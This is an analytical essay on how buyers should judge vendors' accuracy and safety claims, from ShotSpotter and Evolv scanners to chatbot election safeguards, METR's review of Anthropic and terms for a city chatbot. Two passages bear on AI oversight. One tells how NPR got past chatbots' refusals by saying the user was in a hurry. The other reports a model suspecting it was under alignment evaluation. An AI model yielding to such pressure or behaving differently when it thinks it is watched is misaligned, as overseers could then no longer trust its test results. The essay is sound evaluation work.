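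Supporters of a replacement also point to victims who waited for help. Hecke's outlet, CWB Chicago, has identified 95 shootings since the shutdown in which a victim in a formerly covered area seems to have waited a long time. Of those victims, 61 percent died, compared with about 21 percent of everyone shot in the city in 2026. Some may have died because of the delay, but the gap greatly overstates the danger of waiting. People with light wounds can usually call for help or get to a hospital, so the victims police find late tend to be the most badly hurt. No matching count exists from the years when the sensors were on.

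Lum reported that on November 18 the council gave Roberts 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay, so the deadline is December 18. An explanation would satisfy the order, so Chicago could start the new year without a system or a trial.

### Sensors that kept listening in New Bedford

New Bedford's contract ended on June 30, 2026, but police still received a ShotSpotter alert, triggered by fireworks, on July 4. Bianchi and Lennon (2026), in *ShotSpotter may not shut down in New Bedford after all*, reported in August that the system was still active and that the city was in new talks with SoundThinking. The police union said officers had answered another alert that week. A police spokesperson called ShotSpotter "a good partner" and told The New Bedford Light that the decision not to renew might not be final.

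Two months earlier, the same department had argued that hundreds of fruitless alerts were a poor use of officers' time. But police can hardly ignore an alert once it arrives, because someone may have been shot. Free alerts after a contract ends therefore keep the system in use and remind the buyer what it would lose.

As in New Bedford, ShotSpotter sensors stayed active after contracts ended in San Diego and San Antonio, South Side Weekly reported. An activist in Chicago suggested that the company benefits from keeping its microphones working in case a friendlier mayor takes office. A simpler explanation is that leaving the sensors up costs less than removing them. Either way, a city with a working network in place can go back to its old supplier far more quickly than it can install a new network.

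### Do cancelled products come back?

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed in 2023, when its engineers moved to SoundThinking. SoundThinking had bought another forecasting product, HunchLab, in 2018 and later sold it as ResourceRouter. A police department that gave up PredPol could therefore buy forecasts from a company that employed the same engineers, although the software would be different.

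New names and owners make old evaluations harder to use. Philadelphia's trial tested HunchLab before it was sold and renamed ResourceRouter. A buyer of ResourceRouter can't assume the software still works the same way, and the seller can dismiss a poor result as out of date. New Orleans accepted this kind of argument when police said ShotSpotter had improved since the city last used it. The system may well have improved, but the city dropped it a second time.

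More often, the city switches to another supplier of the same kind of technology. Denver has used ShotSpotter for ten years, and its current $4.7 million contract ends on December 31, 2026. In August the police said they were reviewing how such technology could help and opening bidding to possible new vendors, according to Axios' *Denver police explore ShotSpotter alternatives* (2026). After a trial, Jackson, Mississippi, removed sensors made by Flock Safety, a company better known for licence plate cameras. Several council members there want to try another company, Mississippi Today reports.

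Cities can also get gunshot detection as an add-on to another product. New Bedford bought 20 licence plate readers from Flock in 2024 and pays about $36,650 a year for them. Flock can add gunshot detection with a separate audio device, which the city does not use. If the city started using it, the council might treat the device as a camera upgrade and not revisit why it had dropped ShotSpotter.

### Terms that make leaving easier

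A fixed end date works best if it leaves the buyer enough time to evaluate the system. In Jackson, police counted a 180-day grace period from the day the city signed the contract, so installing the sensors used up part of the trial. The trial period should start when the system goes live, and the evaluation should finish before the service ends.

Buyers of a full subscription also need time to negotiate or replace it before it expires. Chicago and Detroit negotiated extensions when their contracts were about to run out, which put them in a weak bargaining position. Sacramento's contract does not renew automatically and seems easy to leave, but its 30-day notice period is too short to find and install another system. A city could instead negotiate an option to extend for a few months at the existing price.

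Performance guarantees have been less useful for ending contracts. New Bedford said it once received a refund because ShotSpotter had fallen below the agreed standards, and then stayed with the company. Chicago's contract also set a performance standard, but the system routinely failed to detect shootings in its coverage area, according to an analysis by South Side Weekly and Type Investigations (2024). A right to cancel after repeated failures would help buyers more than a refund for a bad month, provided that the vendor can't meet the standard by sending more false alerts.

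A city that cancels may also lose the evidence it needs for its next decision. Chicago does not own the data SoundThinking collected, which makes it harder to evaluate the old system. Council members discussed this at a hearing in June 2026, CBS News reported. The city is now choosing among nine bidders, one of which holds years of recordings and alerts from the same streets. A contract could require the seller to hand over a full copy of the data at the end, and let the city share it with evaluators and, with suitable privacy protections, with competing bidders.

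## How far do these lessons apply to safety claims for today's AI products?

Most of these lessons apply, because sellers of AI products also quote figures that buyers can easily mistake for measures of something else. Outside checks between 2024 and 2026 found that one text detector did little better than guessing and that a popular chatbot got a third of voting questions wrong. AI products change much faster than police technology, so test results go out of date sooner, but sellers can also run randomised trials far more cheaply. The lessons help least with catastrophic risks, which no field trial can measure.

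### From blocked requests to fewer people harmed

An AI safety claim is a seller's statement that an AI product will avoid or prevent a stated harm, or do so at a stated rate. These claims fall into the same four levels as claims about police technology:

| Level of claim | Filter for harmful requests | Chatbot answers about voting |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The filter blocks 99 percent of harmful requests | The registration deadline is right |
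| Usefulness | People it refuses can't easily get the same help elsewhere | Voters learn more than a search engine would have told them |
| Action | Those people give up their plans | Voters register in time |
| Outcome | Users and others are harmed less often | Fewer people lose the chance to vote |

Sellers' figures are often at the first level. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes the company's test of two models behind its chatbot, Claude, on 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 percent of the time, which works out to one failure in 600.

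A product with a perfect score on 300 harmful requests could still fail on up to 1 percent of similar requests. Harmful requests are also much rarer in real use than in such a test. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations, found requests that broke the company's election rules in about 0.002 percent of them, or one in 50,000. In a million conversations, a filter that caught 99 percent of these requests and wrongly blocked 0.2 percent of everything else would block about 20 harmful requests and 2,000 harmless ones, so only about 1 percent of the requests it blocked would be harmful.

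Anthropic also checked how often questions about the midterms made Claude search the web. Opus searched 92 percent of the time and Sonnet 95 percent, and the company concluded that users were "consistently routed to up-to-date information". But a chatbot can search the web and still give the wrong deadline, so these rates don't measure how often the answers were correct.

Some evidence about usefulness comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which found that people who looked up political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who used a search engine. An error rate can look worse without such a comparison. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. One expert told NPR that a teacher whose students did that well with a search engine would be "ecstatic".

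### Two claims that a US regulator challenged

The *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) describes walk-through scanners, sold by Evolv, that use electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of hidden objects. More than 800 US schools had them. Evolv advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70 percent compared with metal detectors. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, accused the company of misrepresenting what the scanners could do.

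The complaint said that in October 2022 a scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials made the system more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50 percent. That probably means half of the people scanned, not half of the alarms, because weapons are so rare in schools that almost all alarms would be false at any setting. A school of 1,000 pupils would then have about 500 unnecessary searches every morning, which would leave little of the promised labour saving.

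One missed knife disproves a claim to detect all weapons, but it isn't enough to estimate what share of weapons the scanners catch. Schools learn of a miss only if someone finds or uses the weapon. Undiscovered misses therefore don't count against a scanner, much as unresolved alerts didn't count against ShotSpotter's accuracy figure because the company treated them as correct.

The proposed settlement banned Evolv from making unsupported claims about detection, false alarms, labour costs and test results. It also required the company to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The BBC, whose investigations had found Evolv's claims false, reported that the company did not admit wrongdoing.

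In the second case, Workado sold a tool that it said could tell AI-written text from human writing with over 98 percent accuracy "across all types of text", according to the Federal Register (2025). The FTC's complaint cited independent testing that found the tool's accuracy on general-purpose text was 53 percent. If half the texts in that test were AI-written, random guessing would have scored about 50 percent.

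The complaint alleged that Workado had trained or fine-tuned the model to work well only on academic writing, so the tool may have been much better on essays than on blog posts. But even a detector with 98 percent accuracy can mislead a teacher. If a tenth of essays are AI-written and the detector is right 98 percent of the time about both kinds, about one in six of the essays it flags would be a student's own work. At 53 percent accuracy, about eight in nine would be.

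The FTC's final order barred Workado from advertising the tool's accuracy without "competent and reliable evidence". The proposed order also required the company to keep its test records, tell its customers about the settlement and report on its compliance for three years (Dori, 2025, *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations*).

Both remedies came after customers had bought the products. They can stop a seller from repeating an unsupported claim, but they don't give the next buyer the correct figure.

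### October's test of voting answers

In October 2026 Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, tested seven chatbots on real voters' questions. McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, and Bot Mutiny summarised them in *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). On questions about how, when and where to vote, 13.9 percent of answers were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

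Error rates varied widely around the average. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If all seven chatbots answered the same number of questions, the other four had an average error rate of about 7 percent. Answers about voting rules are also much easier to check than gunshot alerts, because officials publish the right answers.

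Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because part of the test used its API, the interface for software developers. The objection is reasonable, since on the consumer site, Claude.ai, the company adds its own instructions to every conversation and shows a banner directing people with voting questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service. But the banner doesn't correct a wrong deadline in an answer, and the nonprofit said it had internally compared answers from the API and the website and found them similar.

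A small public test could settle this by putting the same questions to the API and the website at the same time. With about 180 questions for each, it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the error rate from 33 to 20 percent. The problem was also foreseeable, because researchers who had tested chatbots through APIs in 2024 acknowledged in Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn't have all the answers* that the answers could differ from those on the websites.

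For a voter, the website is the right thing to test. But a city that builds its own chatbot through the API may not get the website's safeguards, so the API results could be a better guide to what its residents would see.

At least one product also changed during the month. On October 20, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that official voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works was now live in ChatGPT. The October error rate may therefore combine answers from before and after the change.

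NPR separately asked five chatbots whom to vote for, and all of them declined at first. NPR got past most of the refusals by saying the user was in a hurry. After two or three prompts, every chatbot except Google's Gemini had given some of NPR's invented voters a list of candidates. OpenAI objected that the experiment deliberately sought this response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that requests for voting advice appeared in about 0.01 percent of US Claude conversations during one week in September.

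Anthropic measured how often people ask for voting advice, and NPR tested what happens when they insist. Anthropic's figure was probably also out of date by the election. In its analysis before the midterms, 0.51 percent of US conversations were about elections or voting. *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the share was more than 5 percent on Election Day. If requests for voting advice rose in proportion, they appeared in about one conversation in 1,000 that day.

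Critics can also choose an indirect measure. States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI connected voters with authoritative election information less than half the time. That is useful to know, but a chatbot can give the right deadline without linking to an official site, and it can search the web and still get the deadline wrong.

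### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined a claim about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company's safety policy sets a threshold for very fast progress, which could produce dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report, whose central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

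The public statement was consistent with that estimate, but readers could not have known from it how close the estimate was to two. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported it as "early signs" of acceleration. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had also criticised an earlier report, from February 2026, for not adequately supporting its conclusion that the risk was very low. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

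METR published its own estimate the same day. Its staff had spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that scores on a combined measure of model ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

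This was a before-and-after comparison, so it could not isolate the effect of AI. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration but said this estimate was substantially uncertain.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used the company's models for free in its work. It was therefore far more independent than the firm ShotSpotter hired to check its accuracy figure, and it saw much more of the relevant evidence. But readers can't check most of METR's reasoning because, according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

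That reason is plausible and not only commercial, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could add to the danger. But the company still decides which evidence the public sees. METR partly made up for this by securing the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company, which would let lawmakers see the full evidence without giving it to competitors.

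On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. Its stated reason was what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

### Auditors by the end of December

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027.

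If the companies pay these auditors, as seems likely, the audits won't be independent evaluations. They can still have value, since companies also pay the accountants who audit their finances. But financial auditors work to detailed public standards and can face legal penalties for bad work. An audit of internal controls may show only that a company follows its own procedures, much as ShotSpotter's audits covered its record-keeping and not its alerts. A buyer should ask what the auditor tested, whether that included the product on offer, and who can read the full findings.

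### How AI products differ from police technology

AI models and their instructions can change within weeks. Anthropic's April figures were for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, but by late September the company had published a safety report on Opus 5.5. A trial as long as Philadelphia's test of crime forecasts, which had two phases of about three months each, could easily outlast the version it was testing.

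Users also adapt. Once someone finds that "in a hurry" gets past a refusal, others can copy it, and a fixed set of test prompts won't catch this. A high block rate gives limited protection against people who keep trying. If a filter blocks 99 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 different wordings has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once.

The most serious harms are rare, which limits statistical power, as it did for shooting deaths. To be 95 percent confident that a harm occurs in fewer than one in a million conversations, an evaluator would need about three million conversations without a case. Someone would also have to recognise any harm, which is difficult if it happens after the user has closed the chat.

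AI models may also recognise a test. UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't prove that the suspicion improved the model's behaviour, but it makes good test results weaker evidence about ordinary use, much as a test firing is less informative if ShotSpotter's reviewers know about it.

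AI companies can run much larger field trials than any police force could. They already keep records of real use, and they can give a new safeguard to a random half of users before releasing it to everyone. Suppose a harmful kind of answer appears in one conversation in 10,000 and the safeguard is supposed to halve that rate. To detect that change, a trial would need about 470,000 conversations in each group, and more if the same users account for many of them. A popular chatbot could reach that number quickly. Detecting a halving of a 14 percent error rate would take only about 300 answers in each group.

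Usage records can show that a voter received the wrong deadline, but not that the voter then missed it. The company also controls the records, so an outside evaluator would need access to them, and users' privacy would have to be protected.

### How good is the analogy?

The commercial incentives are similar. The seller often chooses the test, holds most of the data and gains from a flattering figure, while the buyer may have no easy way to check. Workado and ShotSpotter both gave accuracy figures that appeared to show more than their evidence could establish.

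Some AI companies' claims are easier to check than claims about gunshot detection. Nobody may ever know what caused an unconfirmed gunshot alert, but a grader can check an AI's answer about a registration deadline by looking up the date. Some AI companies are also more open than SoundThinking, which treats its alerts as trade secrets. Anthropic published its test for political bias so that others could repeat it, and it let METR read its private risk report.

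Sellers can also object that old results are unfair to products that improve quickly. They are often right, but the new version may still have the fault. A seller that calls a bad result out of date should have to provide a new one and stop quoting its own old results.

The analogy is weakest for catastrophic risk. A city can wait for a year of burglary figures, but nobody should wait for catastrophes to happen, so the evidence has to come from inspecting companies, testing models for dangerous abilities and watching for warning signs. A randomised trial would be pointless, but a company should still define its warning thresholds precisely in advance and let someone else judge whether it has crossed them. Anthropic's estimate of just under two shows how much can depend on that judgment.

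### Purchase terms for a city chatbot

Suppose a city wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about permits, benefits and voting. The seller says no more than 2 percent of its answers are wrong, and the city expects 20,000 questions a month (these numbers are invented). Even if the claim is true, residents could get up to 400 wrong answers a month.

The contract should define the error rate as the share of wrong or outdated answers in a random sample of residents' real questions, since the seller's own test questions may be easier. It should also limit refusals, because a chatbot that refused every question would make no errors. If graders can't tell whether an answer is right, they should report it in a separate category and not count it as correct. The city should set a stricter limit for errors that could make someone lose a benefit or a vote. Such errors made up about two-fifths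 of the total in October's voting test.

The city should compare the chatbot with its website's search page and its telephone staff by putting the same questions to them. If the staff get 5 percent wrong, a chatbot that gets 4 percent wrong falls short of the seller's promise but still improves the service. The city might then keep the chatbot at a lower price.

**Sample size.** The city could grade 500 answers and treat 16 or more errors as a failure:

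| True error rate | Expected errors in 500 answers | Chance of failing the test |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 5% |
| 3% | 15 | 43% |
| 4% | 20 | 85% |
| 6% | 30 | Over 99% |

At five minutes per answer, grading would take about 42 hours. The test would usually catch a chatbot with twice the promised error rate, but it would often pass one with a 3 percent error rate. A city that wants to catch the 3 percent rate reliably needs a larger sample.

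The city should choose and pay the evaluator, who should test the chatbot as residents use it, with the same instructions, search tools and filters. That would prevent a dispute like the one over Claude's API. The evaluator should also have access to conversation records and the right to publish. If the seller needs to keep something secret, the evaluator should be free, as METR was, to say so and to explain whether the findings depend on it.

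**The contract should require a retest after each update.** The seller should announce changes to the model, its instructions or its sources in advance, and keep the old version running until the new one passes. Each test needs new questions, because a seller could tune the chatbot to the old ones. Testing every update in full may be impractical, since grading would take more than 1,000 hours a year if updates came every two weeks. The contract could instead require a full test for a new model and a shorter one for minor changes.

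The White House budget office's memo *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) directed federal agencies to guard against dependence on a single vendor and to provide for continued testing after a purchase. It does not bind cities, but they could ask vendors for similar terms.

With six tests a year, a chatbot whose true error rate is the promised 2 percent still has about a one in four chance of failing at least once. A first failure should therefore require the seller to fix the problem and pay for a second test. If the chatbot fails again, the city should be able to leave the contract with a refund and a full copy of its records. A chatbot with a 2 percent error rate would fail both tests about once in 400 tries, while one with a 4 percent rate that the seller didn't fix would fail both about 70 percent of the time. Some of Evolv's school customers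 had to wait for a regulator to release them from their contracts, and this exit clause would spare the city that wait.
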